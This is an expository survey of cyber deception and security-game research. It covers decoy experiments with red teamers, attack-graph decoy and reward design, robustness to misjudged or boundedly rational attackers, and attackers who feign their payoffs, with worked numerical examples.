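In the Tularosa study, deception still worked on attackers who had been warned about it, although many security specialists assume that it stops working once attackers know. With decoys present, warned participants reported no more successes than unwarned ones, and one warned participant said that every machine had begun to look like a trap. The warned group also attacked twice as many decoys (3.4 on average, against 1.7) and set off their first decoy alert after 12 minutes instead of 21, perhaps because they went looking for the deception.

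Ferguson-Walter and colleagues go further and suggest that decoys may work better when attackers know that deception is in use. The evidence for this is weaker. Only 11 of the 30 warned participants tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 of the 30 unwarned ones. The researchers interpret this as showing that the warned group made less progress, but it could also mean that the warning helped them avoid the decoys. The analysis also covers many measures and omits the comparisons that found no significant difference, so some of the reported differences may be due to chance.

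*Lessons Learned from SunDEW* (2020), which tested deception inside applications, found that attackers who knew about the deception were harder to deceive. They were also more cautious, avoiding automated attacks and taking time to understand the application before they acted. That caution would suit a defender who only wants to delay intruders, but not one who wants to catch them.

Warning attackers about decoys might work even when there are none. In a later phase of the small study, the three red teamers were told that the network contained decoys when it had none. They spent a lot of time searching, confidently labelled real machines as decoys and never concluded that there were none. The Tularosa study, with many more people, found no statistically significant effect of a false warning. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think its simulated network may have been too tidy, because a real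 network has faults and oddities that a suspicious attacker can mistake for signs of decoys. *Decoys in Cybersecurity* (2021) tests a related trick, in which the defender disguises real machines as honeypots (traps set up for intruders) and honeypots as real machines.

These results come from professionals who faced no punishment if caught and had only a day for work that often takes them a week or more. A criminal with more time and more to lose might be more careful. Some of the effects may also depend on human psychology. An automated attacker might not become frustrated or doubt its tools, but it would still waste attempts on decoys it could not distinguish from real machines.

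### Can a defender be observed and still deceive?

A security game assumes that the attacker observes the defender's commitment. It seems inconsistent to plan patrols on that assumption and then rely on deceiving the same attacker about what a target is worth, because someone who can study guards for weeks might also find out which valuables are fake.

An attacker who has observed the patrols still doesn't know where the guard will be on the day, which partly answers the objection. Making machines look alike works in the same way. In the three-machine example, the defender could publish her whole plan and an informed attacker would still get only 5, because he wouldn't know which machine was which. Schlenker et al. and Thakoor et al. both assume that the plan has leaked, for instance through an insider, so the objection doesn't apply to their robust plans. The defender does have to hide each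 machine's identity, and a disguise would fail if, say, the flow of ordinary traffic revealed which machine was valuable.

The objection does apply to designs that lead the attacker to a false conclusion, such as the fake bait at target 2 or the machine worth 1 disguised as the one worth 10. In the three-machine game, keeping the plan secret helps the defender only against an attacker who believes the displays, because one who distrusts them can always pick at random and get 5 on average.

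The experiments show that such people exist, and an attacker may learn more about some things than others from surveillance. For example, he can see guards from the street but not the contents of a server. A defender can also try to falsify what the attacker does observe. Nguyen and Xu study a defender who misleads the attacker about how heavily she patrols. They model three attackers of increasing sophistication and prove that the deception works better against some than others.

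The Tularosa results are a limited reply to the objection, because participants learned only that there might be deception, whereas the informed attacker in the models knows the plan. The last phase of the small study, in which the three red teamers read the decoy system's user guide beforehand, came closest to testing an informed attacker. They still found the decoys harder to identify than they had expected, but they knew what would set off an alert and avoided detection. To do so, they had to use slower methods and stop sending traffic over the network, so the decoys still delayed them.

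Another reply is to change the deception when it stops working. Ferguson-Walter, Fugate and colleagues argue that attackers get used to a fixed trick, so decoy systems should adapt to what an intruder does. In the three-machine example, compared with making all the machines look alike, the defender gains 4 from each attacker she fools and loses 2 to each informed one. Suppose ten attackers come one after another, and once the trick is known, all the later ones are informed. With a fixed disguise, she must fool at least four of them to do better than with identical displays, but fooling one is enough if she can switch to identical displays after the first informed attack. To do this, she must be able to recognise that the attacker was informed and reconfigure her network much faster than these models assume.

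## Shaping attacks that unfold in several steps

An intruder in a computer network usually has to break into several machines in turn before he reaches anything valuable, and he can change his route when a step fails. The defender can still influence him by changing what he expects to gain, but she has to work out how a change at one machine affects his choices at all the others.

### Attack graphs and plans

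An attack graph maps the routes an attacker can take through a network. In *Learning Adaptive Defense Strategies* (2026), each node is a machine or a level of access, each edge is a step that exploits a weakness, and a path from an entry point to a target is a complete attack. A probabilistic attack graph adds the probability that each step succeeds.

The attacker then faces a Markov decision process, the standard model of planning under uncertainty. It consists of states (where he is), actions (what he can try there), the probability that each action leads to each next state, and rewards. These probabilities depend only on his current state and action, not on how he got there. A policy is a plan that gives an action for every state, and the attacker wants the one with the highest expected total reward. Many models apply a discount factor, which makes a reward worth less the later it comes.

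Suppose the attacker is at a junction with two routes. One reaches a true target worth 10 with probability 0.5, and the other reaches a decoy that appears to be worth y with probability 0.8. If a failed step ends the attack, the first route is worth 5 to him and the second is worth 0.8y, so he takes the second only if y is at least 6.25. If the defender reduces his payoff for trying the first route by 1, whether or not he succeeds, that route is worth 4 and y needs to be at least 5.

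A decoy further away has to look more valuable. If reaching it took three steps, each with a success rate of 0.8, the attacker would get there 51.2% of the time, and the decoy would have to look worth 9.77. Wei and colleagues prove the general rule that an extra unit of reward raises a plan's value by the (discounted) frequency with which the plan collects it.

The answer also changes if the attacker can return to the junction after a failure and try the other route. Trying the true target first is then worth 5 + 0.4y to him, and trying the decoy first is worth 0.8y + 1. The decoy now has to look worth 10, as much as the real target. If the defender set it at 6.25, the attacker would try the true target first. *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers* (2026) warns that a defender can lose a great deal by making this kind of mistake, which is to assume that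 the attacker follows a simple rule when he can switch routes.

### Choosing decoy values and action costs

Ma, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Decoy Resource Allocation for Proactive Defense in Probabilistic Attack Graphs*, give the defender both of the levers in the junction example. She can give each decoy an apparent value, as long as the values add up to no more than a budget h, and she can make certain actions costly for the attacker. She knows what he is after, he cannot tell decoys from real targets, and the attack ends when he reaches either. Her problem is to

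choose action costs x and decoy values y to maximise the chance that he reaches a decoy,

subject to his plan being the best one for him, given x and y.

The defender faces a bilevel problem, with ties broken in her favour. In a game with n targets, she could try each of the attacker's n possible replies. Here a reply is a plan that specifies an action in every state, so even ten states with four actions each give him about a million plans.

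Ben-Porat, Mansour and colleagues (2024) show in *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs* that a closely related problem is NP-hard because it contains the knapsack problem. To see why, suppose the attacker enters the network at one of three points, each leading to one true target and one decoy that is just as easy to reach.

| Entry point | Chance that he enters there | Value of the true target |
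|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 5 |
| B | 30% | 4 |
| C | 25% | 3 |

To divert the attacker at any point, the defender must make the decoy there look worth as much as the true target. This takes 5 units of budget at point A, 4 at B and 3 at C. Point A gives the most diversion per unit, but with a budget of 7, choosing A leaves too little for B or C, and she diverts 45% of attacks. Using the budget on B and C instead diverts 55%. With a budget of 6.9, she can no longer cover both B and C, so she can divert at most 45%. Ben-Porat and colleagues point out that sudden jumps like this make standard bilevel methods of little use for this problem.

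The problem is much easier if the defender knows exactly which plan she wants the attacker to follow. A linear program can then find suitable rewards, as Wu, Ma and colleagues (2024) note in *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes*. A less specific aim can be harder. *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (2022) proves that when a designer only wants to keep an agent away from certain actions, even an approximately optimal change in rewards is NP-hard to find. The designer presumably has to choose among many acceptable plans, each of which needs different rewards.

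Ben-Porat and colleagues give fast approximate methods for two special cases. One is a tree, where each state after the first has only one state leading to it. If the designer may exceed her budget by a small fraction, their algorithm gives her at least the best result possible within the original budget. It relies on the fact that an efficient bonus leaves the agent no better off. At the junction, a decoy that looks worth 6.25 gives the attacker an expected payoff of 5, the same as without it. The algorithm can therefore calculate what each state is worth to the agent before it sets any bonus, and work backwards from the ends of the tree. The other case is a process with a fixed number of steps in which each action has only one possible outcome. Neither case fits most networks well, since an intruder can often reach the same machine by several routes and his exploits sometimes fail.

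### Working backwards from a plan

Ma and colleagues simplify the problem by assuming that the defender has already placed the decoys and must give each one some value. Her payoff then depends only on the attacker's plan, because the same plan reaches the decoys just as often whether they look worth 2 or 20. The values matter only because they affect which plan he chooses, so she can search directly among the plans that some permitted choice of values would make best for him.

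This assumption removes the choice of locations, but dividing the budget can still be hard. In the example with three entry points, the defender already knew where every decoy was.

The algorithm starts from some plan for the attacker and alternates between two steps. The first step shifts the plan towards the decoys, as if the attacker were working for the defender. He might not follow the new plan under any permitted design, since he has no reason to avoid a real target. The second step therefore looks for the decoy values and action costs that bring his own choices closest to that plan. The next round starts from the plan he would follow under those values and costs. The algorithm stops when a round no longer noticeably improves the defender's payoff.

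The second step is inverse reinforcement learning, which finds rewards that make a given plan optimal or nearly optimal. Chan and colleagues treat it as a method related to inverse optimisation, for large problems with many successive decisions. Researchers normally use it to infer an expert's goals from their behaviour. Here, the defender instead supplies the behaviour she wants to see, and the method returns the rewards she should display.

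Ma and colleagues use a version in which the attacker does not always take the best action, but takes better ones more often. At the junction, with the amount of randomness set to a standard level, he would choose the decoy route with probability

exp(0.8y) / (exp(0.8y) + exp(5)).

To make the attacker take that route 90% of the time, the defender would have to make the decoy look worth about 9. If her budget allows only 8, the closest she can get is 80%. At 6.25, a perfectly rational attacker would be indifferent between the routes, and this attacker takes each one half the time.

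Their paper describes the attacker as rational, so this version does not quite match the paper's model. A follow-up by Ma, Han and colleagues, *Optimal Resource Allocation for Proactive Defense with Deception in Probabilistic Attack Graphs*, keeps inverse reinforcement learning only for attackers who make mistakes. For a rational attacker, it writes the attacker's planning problem as a linear program whose variables are how often he takes each action in each state. It then replaces that program with its KKT conditions and solves the resulting single-level problem with Gurobi.

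### Results on small networks

In the main test, the attacker moves through an attack graph with one true target, worth 1 to him, and two decoys. The other tests use grids where a robot tries to reach a goal while avoiding cells with sensors. Each move has a 20% chance of taking the robot sideways. The "no value" rows show the baseline, in which the decoys still trap an attacker who lands on them but do not attract him.

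| Setting | Attacks that reach a true target | Defender's value |
|---|---|---|
| Attack graph, decoys with no value | 60.3% | 0.149 |
| Attack graph, budget of 3 | 8.6% | 0.653 |
| 6 × 6 grid, decoys with no value | 99.0% | near 0 |
| 6 × 6 grid, first decoy positions, budget of 4 | 9.9% | 0.388 |
| The same, with action costs | 8.6% | 0.394 |
| 6 × 6 grid, second decoy positions | 4.0% | 0.699 |
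| The same, with action costs | 0.3% | 0.730 |
| 10 × 10 grid, decoys with no value | 82.4% | 0.002 |
| 10 × 10 grid, decoys with value | 5.1% | 0.403 |

Ma and colleagues interpret the defender's value, which is 0.653 on the attack graph, as the probability that the attacker reaches a decoy. Attacks in the model end only at a target or a decoy, so this value and the attacker's success rate should add up to 100%, but they add up to only about 74%. The discount factor may explain the gap, because it gives less weight to decoys that the attacker reaches later. If so, the true probability is higher than 0.653.

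The defender's value also understates the benefit of the action costs. With the second decoy positions, the action costs raise her value by only 4.4% but cut successful attacks from 4.0% to 0.3%. Her objective counts only how often the attacker reaches a decoy, so she gains nothing when he reaches neither a decoy nor the true target. A defender who mainly wants to protect the true target should instead minimise the attacker's chance of reaching it.

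Moving the decoys raised the defender's value from 0.388 to 0.699, a much larger change than adding action costs made, even though the decoys in the better positions needed a total apparent value of only 2.1 instead of 3.8. The algorithm takes the decoys' locations as given, so it leaves out the decision that mattered most in this test. The defender could try every set of locations, but the number of sets grows quickly. If about 30 of the 36 cells could hold a decoy, there would be 435 possible pairs. In the follow-up, solving this grid took 0.17 seconds for the rational attacker and 538 seconds for the one who makes mistakes. At those speeds, trying every pair would take a little over a minute for the rational attacker and about 65 hours for the other.

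On the 10 × 10 grid, the times rise to 0.89 and 2,112 seconds. Real networks are far larger. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (2026) studies Active Directory, the Microsoft system that many organisations use to manage accounts and machines, on graphs with about 100,000 nodes and a million edges. The defender places honeypots to minimise the attacker's chance of gaining control of the whole system. This problem is also computationally hard, whether or not the attacker can see the honeypots, but a mixed-integer program handled graphs of this size. A defender could perhaps use such a method to choose the locations and then set the decoy values on a smaller part of the network.

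In the tests on the attack graph and the 6 × 6 grid, the best decoys looked at least as valuable as the real target, and in some cases twice as valuable. The decoys work only if the attacker believes they are as valuable as they look.

### Paying several planners at once

In the side-payment framework of Wei and colleagues, each follower has his own Markov decision process. The leader makes real payments for particular actions in particular states, and these payments can differ between followers. Her payoff depends on what the followers do together, but no follower's actions affect another's rewards or chances of success. Unlike some earlier work, the framework allows a follower to have several equally good plans.

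Their algorithm adjusts the payments and the followers' plans together. At each step, it compares the plan the leader is currently considering for a follower with the follower's own best plan. It raises the payment for actions that are more frequent in the first plan and lowers it for those more frequent in the second, while also trying to keep the total cost down. Inverse reinforcement learning in Ma and colleagues' algorithm uses the same comparison, but there the defender has a fixed budget and isn't penalized for spending within it.

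For the convergence result, Wei and colleagues assume that all rewards and payments are bounded and that the cost function is smooth. They prove that the algorithm approaches a stationary point, where no small change in the payments or plans improves the leader's result while the followers still act in their own interest. With K steps of size ξ, the remaining error is of order

√ξ + 1/√(ξK).

More steps alone do not remove the first term, so greater accuracy also requires smaller steps. With the best step size, halving the error takes 16 times as many steps.

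The proof requires the slope of a follower's payoff to be at least a fixed multiple of what he could gain by switching to his best plan. This can fail when followers choose each action with probability proportional to an exponential, as in the junction example. A follower who takes a worthless action 99% of the time when another is worth 1 would gain almost 1 by switching completely. But the slope at that point is only about 0.01, and it approaches zero as he takes the worthless action more often. The guarantee therefore holds only if the followers' plans never come close to choosing one action with certainty.

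Even a valid guarantee of this kind can leave the leader far from the best result. In an example by Wei and colleagues, she gains 5 if one of two followers changes his destination and 6 if both do. The first follower will change for a payment of 1 and the second for 2.

| Payments | Leader's gain | Leader's payoff after payments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 1 to the first follower | 5 | 4 |
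| 2 to the second follower | 5 | 3 |
| Both | 6 | 3 |

All four rows are stationary points. If the leader offers nothing, a small payment costs her money without changing anyone's behaviour, so an algorithm that takes small steps could stop there and miss the payoff of 4.

Their simulation shows the same problem. Two robots on a 6 × 6 grid prefer one goal, but the leader wants both to go to less attractive ones. With initial side payments of 2 to each robot, the algorithm reached a payoff of 0.07 when it started from the robots' own best plans, 1.75 when one robot was likely to do what the leader wanted and the other unlikely to, and 8.94 when it started from the plans that were best for her. Ma and colleagues found similar final values from different starting plans, so how much the starting plan matters seems to depend on the game. In either setting, the designer should try several starting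 plans, including the one she would choose if she controlled the followers. The payoff from that plan, with no payments, is also an upper limit against which she can judge the result.

### When the followers are hostile

Wei and colleagues consider cooperative followers and leave those who may work against the leader to future research. Hostile followers would, first of all, break ties differently. In the example above, an offer of exactly 1 leaves the follower indifferent, and a hostile one would keep his original destination. The leader would then get −1 instead of 4, because the cost function charges her for payments she offers even if nobody collects them. An offer of 1.01 would give her 3.99. But small increases do not always solve the problem. Wu and colleagues show that on some graphs no change in the rewards can give the attacker a single best plan.

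Independence is also a stronger assumption for attackers. One intruder may break into a machine and leave a way in for others, or warn them about a decoy. Each attacker's best plan then depends on what the others do, so the leader can no longer calculate the plans one by one.

The defender often cannot tell attackers apart, so she may not be able to make each one a separate offer either. *Active Inference via Incentive Design* (2025) models a leader who faces a follower of unknown type. She makes a single public offer, which types may value differently, and must weigh its cost against what she learns about his type from his response. Suppose a more skilled attacker at the junction reaches the true target 70% of the time instead of 50%. He takes the decoy route only if the decoy looks worth at least 8.75, so a defender who wants to divert both kinds of attacker must make it look worth that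 much to everyone.

Real payments, like real bait, may also attract more attackers. If the defender uses decoys instead, she should account for how her losses from several attackers combine. Suppose two attackers each have an independent 50% chance of reaching the same secret, and she loses 10 if at least one succeeds. Diverting an attacker costs her 3 and prevents him from reaching the secret. Her expected loss, including that cost, is 7.5 if she diverts neither, 8 if she diverts one and 6 if she diverts both. If she considered the attackers one at a time, she would conclude that neither was worth diverting.

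## When the defender is wrong about the attacker

A defender who designs payoffs has to estimate what the attacker wants, and changing the payoffs makes some errors in that estimate more harmful. Suppose that in the two-target example she adds the fine of 2 at target 1 and adjusts the guard's time to match, with 55.6% at target 1 and 44.4% at target 2. She expects an attack on target 2 and a payoff of −0.78. But if an uncaught attack on target 1 is worth 9 to the attacker, not the 8 she assumed, he expects 1.78 there and only 1.33 at target 2. He attacks target 1, and she gets −3.33. If she had made the same mistake but left his payoffs alone, she would have got −2.5.

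The loss is larger with the fine because the guard spends less time at target 1. The size of her mistake hardly matters, because she had left the attacker indifferent and a true reward of 8.01 would have been enough to send him to target 1.

The defender can protect herself with little loss by planning for an attacker whose reward at target 1 is 9. The guard then spends 42.1% of the time at target 2, the attacker strikes there whether his reward at target 1 is 8 or 9, and she gets −0.89. If she planned for 9 without the fine, she would get −1.24, so planning for 9 removes little of the fine's benefit.

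If the defender plans for a reward of 9 when it is 8, her payoff is 0.12 lower than if she had planned for the correct reward. If she plans for 8 when it is 9, her payoff is 2.44 lower. She should therefore plan for 8 only if she thinks the chance of 9 is below about 5%.

If the defender has underestimated the reward, every attack will fall on target 1. The same will happen if the attacker merely breaks ties against her, but she can tell the two cases apart by moving one percentage point of guard time back to target 1. That is enough to make an attacker who was breaking ties stop attacking target 1, but if she has underestimated the reward by 1, she needs to move 2.3 points.

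### Ties that a patrol cannot break

Moving a little guard time does not settle every tie. Guo and colleagues prove that it works if a guard who can protect a group of targets can also skip any of them, and if the target that the defender wants attacked has some coverage to remove.

One of their examples breaks the first condition. A single guard protects either targets 1, 2 and 3 together or target 4 alone.

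| | Attacker, no guard | Attacker, caught | Defender, no guard | Defender, attacker caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Target 2 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 100 |
| Target 3 | 3 | −3 | −2 | 2 |
| Target 4 | 4 | −8 | −3 | 30 |

If the guard divides the time evenly, targets 1, 2 and 3 are all worth zero to the attacker, and target 4 is worth −2. In the strong Stackelberg equilibrium he breaks the tie by striking target 2, which gives the defender 50. But she cannot make him prefer target 2. If she moves any time towards the group of three, he prefers target 1, and if she moves any towards target 4, he prefers target 3. Either way she gets about zero. She does better than that with a quite different plan, in which the guard spends just over 64% of the time with the group. The attacker then strikes target 4, and she gets about 8.79.

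A defender who can change payoffs has another way to break this tie. If she keeps the even split and raises the attacker's reward at target 2 by 0.1, target 2 is worth 0.05 to him and nothing else is worth more than zero, so he attacks it and she gets 50.

Payoff design can also create a tie that the defender cannot break. Suppose the guard in the two-target example is on duty only 30% of the time and spends all of it at target 1. With the original payoffs, target 1 is worth 5 to the attacker and target 2 is worth 4. A bait of 1 at target 2 makes them equal. If the defender's design budget is exactly 1, she has no money left to break the tie, and she cannot break it by removing guard time from target 2 because there is none there. She gets −3 if the attacker chooses target 2 and −6.4 if he chooses target 1. With a budget of 1.01, she could be sure of −3. A defender who calculates the smallest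 sufficient budget and asks for exactly that much could easily end up in this position.

She can check for such ties before she deploys anything. For each target, a linear program finds the patrol that makes the attacker prefer that target by the widest margin. If that margin is zero, she should not plan on an attack there. Guo and colleagues drop these targets and solve the game for the rest. They call the result an inducible Stackelberg equilibrium. It gives the defender the highest payoff she can secure by small adjustments, and in their tests with up to 400 targets it took about as long to compute as the strong equilibrium.

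Guo and colleagues also measured how often the difference matters in ten sets of random games with 400 to 800 targets and three to five guards. The strong equilibrium overstated what the defender could secure in 18% to 38% of games, and in 4% to 14% another plan would have secured her more. These rates are probably too high for real games, because all payoffs were drawn from the whole numbers between −5 and 5, which makes exact coincidences common. If rewards could take any decimal value, an unbreakable tie would almost never occur. But a target that the defender can make more attractive by only 0.001 is hardly safer, so she should also check the size of the margin.

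The defender would notice that small shifts in guard time move attacks between targets, but never to the one she planned for.

### Attackers who do not maximise

So far the attacker has always chosen the target with the highest expected payoff. Yang (2014), in *Human Adversaries in Security Games*, calls this a reasonable starting point for the first deployed systems, but warns that people often decide in other ways. The usual alternative is quantal response, the idea behind Ma and colleagues' model of network attackers who make mistakes. In a security game, such an attacker strikes target i with probability

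qᵢ = exp(λUᵢᵃ) / Σ exp(λUⱼᵃ),

where the sum runs over all targets. If λ is zero, he chooses at random, and as λ grows he comes closer to always choosing the best target.

Such an attacker is a problem for a defender who relies on fines. If λ = 0.76, a value researchers estimated in early experiments, the fine of 2 and the patrol that suits an exact maximiser make both targets equally attractive, so the attacker strikes each half the time. The defender gets −2.06 on average, worse than the −1.81 she would get with no fine and the original patrol.

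She can recover some of the loss by guarding target 1 more heavily. The table compares four patrols, all with the fine in place.

| Patrol planned for | Time at target 2 | Payoff against an exact maximiser | Payoff at λ = 0.76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exact maximiser | 44.4% | −0.78 | −2.06 |
| An exact maximiser whose reward may be 9 | 42.1% | −0.89 | −1.80 |
| Bounded losses (MATCH) | 37.1% | −1.14 | −1.50 |
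| An attacker with λ = 0.76 | 34.1% | −1.30 | −1.45 |

Without the fine, the defender's best patrol against this attacker gives her −1.53. The fine therefore improves her payoff by only 0.08, compared with 0.35 against an exact maximiser.

The third row uses an algorithm called MATCH. Pita, John and colleagues (2012), in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, designed it for a defender who would rather not model the attacker's mistakes at all. An earlier method, COBRA, protected her against every reply within a fixed distance of the attacker's best one, but gave her no protection beyond that distance. MATCH instead limits her loss in proportion to his. If he strikes target j when target i is best for him, she may lose at most β times what he loses:

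Uᵢᵈ − Uⱼᵈ ≤ β(Uᵢᵃ − Uⱼᵃ).

A very large β gives the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, and β = 0 gives the plan with the best worst case. With β = 1 in the example, the attacker and the defender each lose 1.31 if the attacker strikes target 1 by mistake. The same patrol would still work if the defender's estimate of the attacker's reward at target 1 were off by 3.5.

Pita and colleagues compared MATCH with BRQR, the best plan against quantal response, in a study of 363 people recruited online who played 8,823 games. In each game, participants attacked one of eight gates protected by three guards. They saw both sides' payoffs and the probability of a guard at each gate. They earned or lost 15 cents for every point in a small sample of their games, though nobody had to pay money back.

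In 100 newly generated games, MATCH did significantly better than BRQR in 42, BRQR did significantly better in 6, and the other 52 showed no significant difference. In four games from earlier research, MATCH did significantly better in two, and the other two showed no significant difference. Pita and colleagues chose the 100 games from 1,000 candidates to cover the range from nearly identical plans to very different ones, so these figures don't show how often MATCH would win in typical games.

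The quantal response model also predicted people's choices poorly. A statistical test rejected its predictions in 83 of the 100 games. To check whether the wrong λ (0.75 in these games) was to blame, Pita and colleagues estimated it again, separately for each of 15 games that MATCH had won, and tested 41 more people. MATCH still did significantly better in 8 of the 15 games and BRQR in none. This comparison favours MATCH because it uses only games MATCH had already won, although fitting λ to each game helps BRQR.

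The new estimates of λ ranged from 0.01 to 1.39, depending on the payoffs. This is a particular problem for payoff design, because a defender who estimates λ from past attacks and then sets a fine has changed the game, and the estimate may no longer hold. MATCH doesn't require an estimate of λ, and it performed well with β fixed at 1 throughout. None of these experiments changed the payoffs partway through, so nobody has tested how people respond to a newly designed fine in such a game.

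Yang's thesis also develops a version of quantal response based on "subjective utility". In its basic form, the attacker adds up weighted scores for coverage, reward and penalty instead of calculating an expected payoff. If people choose this way, a fine would deter them equally at a well-guarded target and a poorly guarded one, and the earlier rule for choosing between a fine and a reward cut would need revising.

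A defender can recognise inexact attackers because they keep striking several targets, including some that are clearly worse for them. If she had instead misjudged a reward, the attacks would all move to one target. When the attackers are inexact, she should widen her margin and perhaps move some of her budget from fines to guards.

### Decoys with room for error

In a network, the defender often cannot shift guards to adjust her design, so Wu and colleagues build the margin into the decoy values.

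At the junction from the previous section, if a failed step ends the attack, the attacker is indifferent between the routes when the decoy looks worth 6.25. If the defender's budget is 8, any affordable value above 6.25 diverts him, but the ordinary method may return any value from 6.25 to 8. Wu and colleagues choose the value with the largest margin, which here is 8. The attacker could then undervalue the decoy by up to 1.75 and still take its route.

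With several decoys, the margin is the largest total error in their apparent values that leaves the attacker's best plan unchanged. The values that make a given plan best for him form a convex region, so if the plan stays best when each decoy's value alone rises or falls by the whole margin, it stays best under every combination of errors within the margin. A mixed-integer linear program can handle these two checks per decoy. Wu and colleagues run it repeatedly, halving the range of possible margins each time.

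Such a margin exists exactly when the defender can get her best payoff without using her whole budget. With a budget of exactly 6.25 at the junction, she can reach the tie but not pass it. The extra spending does not reduce her payoff in this model because the budget is a hard limit.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on two grids and an attack graph like those Ma and colleagues used. The defender's value measures how often the attacker reaches a decoy, with later arrivals discounted.

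| Setting | Value if ties go her way | Ordinary design, ties against her | Robust design, ties against her | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 grid | 0.433 | 0.398 | 0.433 | 0.087 |
| 10 × 10 grid | 0.495 | 0.494 | 0.495 | 0.061 |
| Attack graph | 0.655 | 0.248 | 0.655 | 1.333 |

The ordinary design for the attack graph gave one decoy an apparent value of 1.218 and the other none. The robust design used the whole budget of 4, giving them 2.667 and 1.333. On the 10 × 10 grid, the ordinary design was about as safe as the robust one, so the benefit of the robust design depends heavily on the network.

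The margin also helps against an attacker who plans imperfectly. If τ measures the randomness in his planning (roughly the inverse of λ), the defender keeps at least a share

1 − 2τ ln(k) / (b(1 − γ))

of her best value, where k is the number of actions available in each state, γ is the discount factor, and b is how much worse his next-best plan is for him. This guarantee is weak. With four actions and a discount factor of 0.95, it promises nothing once τ is more than about b/55.

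In simulations on the attack graph with τ = 0.1, the robust design gave the defender 0.583 and the ordinary one 0.407. But on the 10 × 10 grid at the same level of randomness, the robust design gave her only 0.001, while a design made for that level would have given her 0.194. A margin protects the defender well against small departures from the attacker's best plan, but poorly if the attacker often acts at random.

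It also covers only errors about how the attacker sees the decoys. At the junction, the defender can easily work out how large an error about the true target she can tolerate, since a decoy that looks worth 8 still diverts the attacker until the true target is worth 12.8 to him. In a larger network, she can't work this out from the calculated margin. The method also assumes that she gains only when the attacker reaches a decoy. Wu and colleagues give an example in which she wants him to pass through a place where she can't put a reward. Two of his routes lead to the same reward, but only one passes through that place, and no margin on the reward makes him choose that route.

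If intruders who can reach the decoys keep passing them by, the defender should first check how valuable the decoys look from outside. She can raise their apparent value if she has budget left; otherwise she needs a different design.

### Learning from the attacker's replies

A defender who repeatedly faces the same attacker can learn what the attacker wants by changing his payoffs and watching how he responds. *Learning in Repeated Multi-Objective Stackelberg Games with Payoff Manipulation* studies this for a leader who offers the follower part of her own payoff. The follower gives each of several goods a fixed weight that the leader doesn't know.

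In one of its test games, the follower must give up 0.2 units of the first good and 0.8 of the second to do what the leader wants. If his weight on the first good is w and his weight on the second is 1 − w, he accepts an offer of c units of the first good when

wc ≥ 0.2w + 0.8(1 − w).

Each informative offer narrows the range of possible values for w. If the attacker accepts 0.7, the leader learns that w is at least 0.615, and if he then refuses 0.35, she learns that it is below 0.842. The true value of w is 0.8, so the lowest offer he accepts is 0.4.

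Each refused offer wastes a round. Under a short-sighted policy, the leader makes the offer with the best expected result in the current round. Under a long-term policy, she also counts what a successful offer would be worth in all the remaining rounds, so she experiments more at the start. Total regret is the shortfall from what she would have earned if she had known the weights. In random games, it was lowest under the long-term policy that uses the whole remaining range of weights to calculate the chance of acceptance, even when there were few rounds.

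The short-sighted version did better, however, in a game built to offer both a safe choice and a risky one. It learned the smallest offer the follower would accept on the safe choice, where a refusal would do little harm, and then made the same offer on the risky one. A defender could likewise test a new fine or bait first where a mistake would do little damage.

The long-term policy is also proven to find the best offer eventually, but the proof assumes unlimited rounds, a leader who already knows what the follower does without any offer, and a follower who never makes a mistake. For the version that did best in the random games, the proof also assumes only two goods. Even the best offer could help the leader in only about 30% to 40% of the random games with two or three goods.

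In a security game, the defender can lose a lot by experimenting. Suppose that the defender in the two-target example has added the fine and believes that the attacker's reward at target 1 is equally likely to be 8 or 9. She could start with the cautious patrol, which gives her −0.89 in either case, or try the riskier one. If the reward is 8, the riskier patrol gains her 0.12 per attack. If it is 9, she loses 2.44 once and then goes back to the cautious patrol. The experiment is worthwhile only if she expects at least 21 attacks. A park with poachers every week might face that many, but an airport should keep the margin.

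The learning method is also vulnerable to mistakes by the follower, because after each reply it discards every set of weights that doesn't fit. If he mistakenly refuses even one offer that he should accept, the leader may rule out his true weights for good. She would notice this when no weights fit all his replies, for example because he refuses an offer and later accepts a smaller one. She could then switch to a model that treats weights that don't fit a reply as less likely, without ruling them out.

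A follower who refuses good offers now to get better ones later is harder to detect. The paper mentions this possibility but leaves it to future work.

### Attackers who pretend

Nguyen and Xu (2019), in *Imitative Attacker Deception in Stackelberg Security Games*, study an attacker who behaves from the beginning as if he had different payoffs. The defender learns the false payoffs and commits to her best patrol against them. If the attacker can imitate any payoffs he chooses, his best lie always leads her to her maximin plan, the patrol that maximizes her worst-case payoff.

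In the two-target example, that patrol spends 70.6% of the time at target 1 and 29.4% at target 2, so an attack on either target gives the defender a payoff of −1.53. With the fine in place, the attacker can get her to choose this patrol by acting as though an uncaught attack on target 1 were worth 17.2 to him, and he then attacks target 2.

The attacker gains nothing by exaggerating further. If target 2 had even less protection, the defender would prefer him to attack target 1 and would plan for that. He would then have to attack target 1 to keep up the pretence, and the guard there would probably catch him.

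| | Defender, honest attacker | Attacker, honest | Defender, lying attacker | Attacker, lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change in payoffs | −1.125 | 1.75 | −1.53 | 2.24 |
| Fine of 2 at target 1 | −0.78 | 1.33 | −1.53 | 2.24 |
| Bait of 2 at target 2 | −0.78 | 2.44 | −1.53 | 3.65 |

The attacker's lie cancels the whole benefit of the fine, and the bait only raises his payoff. The maximin patrol depends only on the defender's own payoffs, so as long as he attacks, she cannot improve it by changing his payoffs. She gets the same payoff as when she could not commit, and she can raise it in the same ways, with more guard time or a smaller loss of her own at target 1.

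However, this is the worst case, and the attacker may find it hard to achieve. He has to know the defender's payoffs to work out the best lie, because the simplest version is to act as if he wanted exactly what she fears. He may also have to make bad attacks while she is learning. For example, if she tried guarding target 2 for 40% of the time, he would have to strike target 1 for an expected payoff of 0.8 when target 2 would give him 1.6. The model leaves out these early losses. Lying also gains him nothing if the two sides' interests are already exactly opposed.

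Outside evidence about the attacker's payoffs limits how much his lies can hurt the defender. If she knows from the market price of what he steals that target 1 can't be worth more than 10 to him, lying about its value can lower her payoff only to −1. In simulations by Nguyen and Xu, the attacker gained more from deception as the range of believable payoffs widened and as he could lie about more targets.

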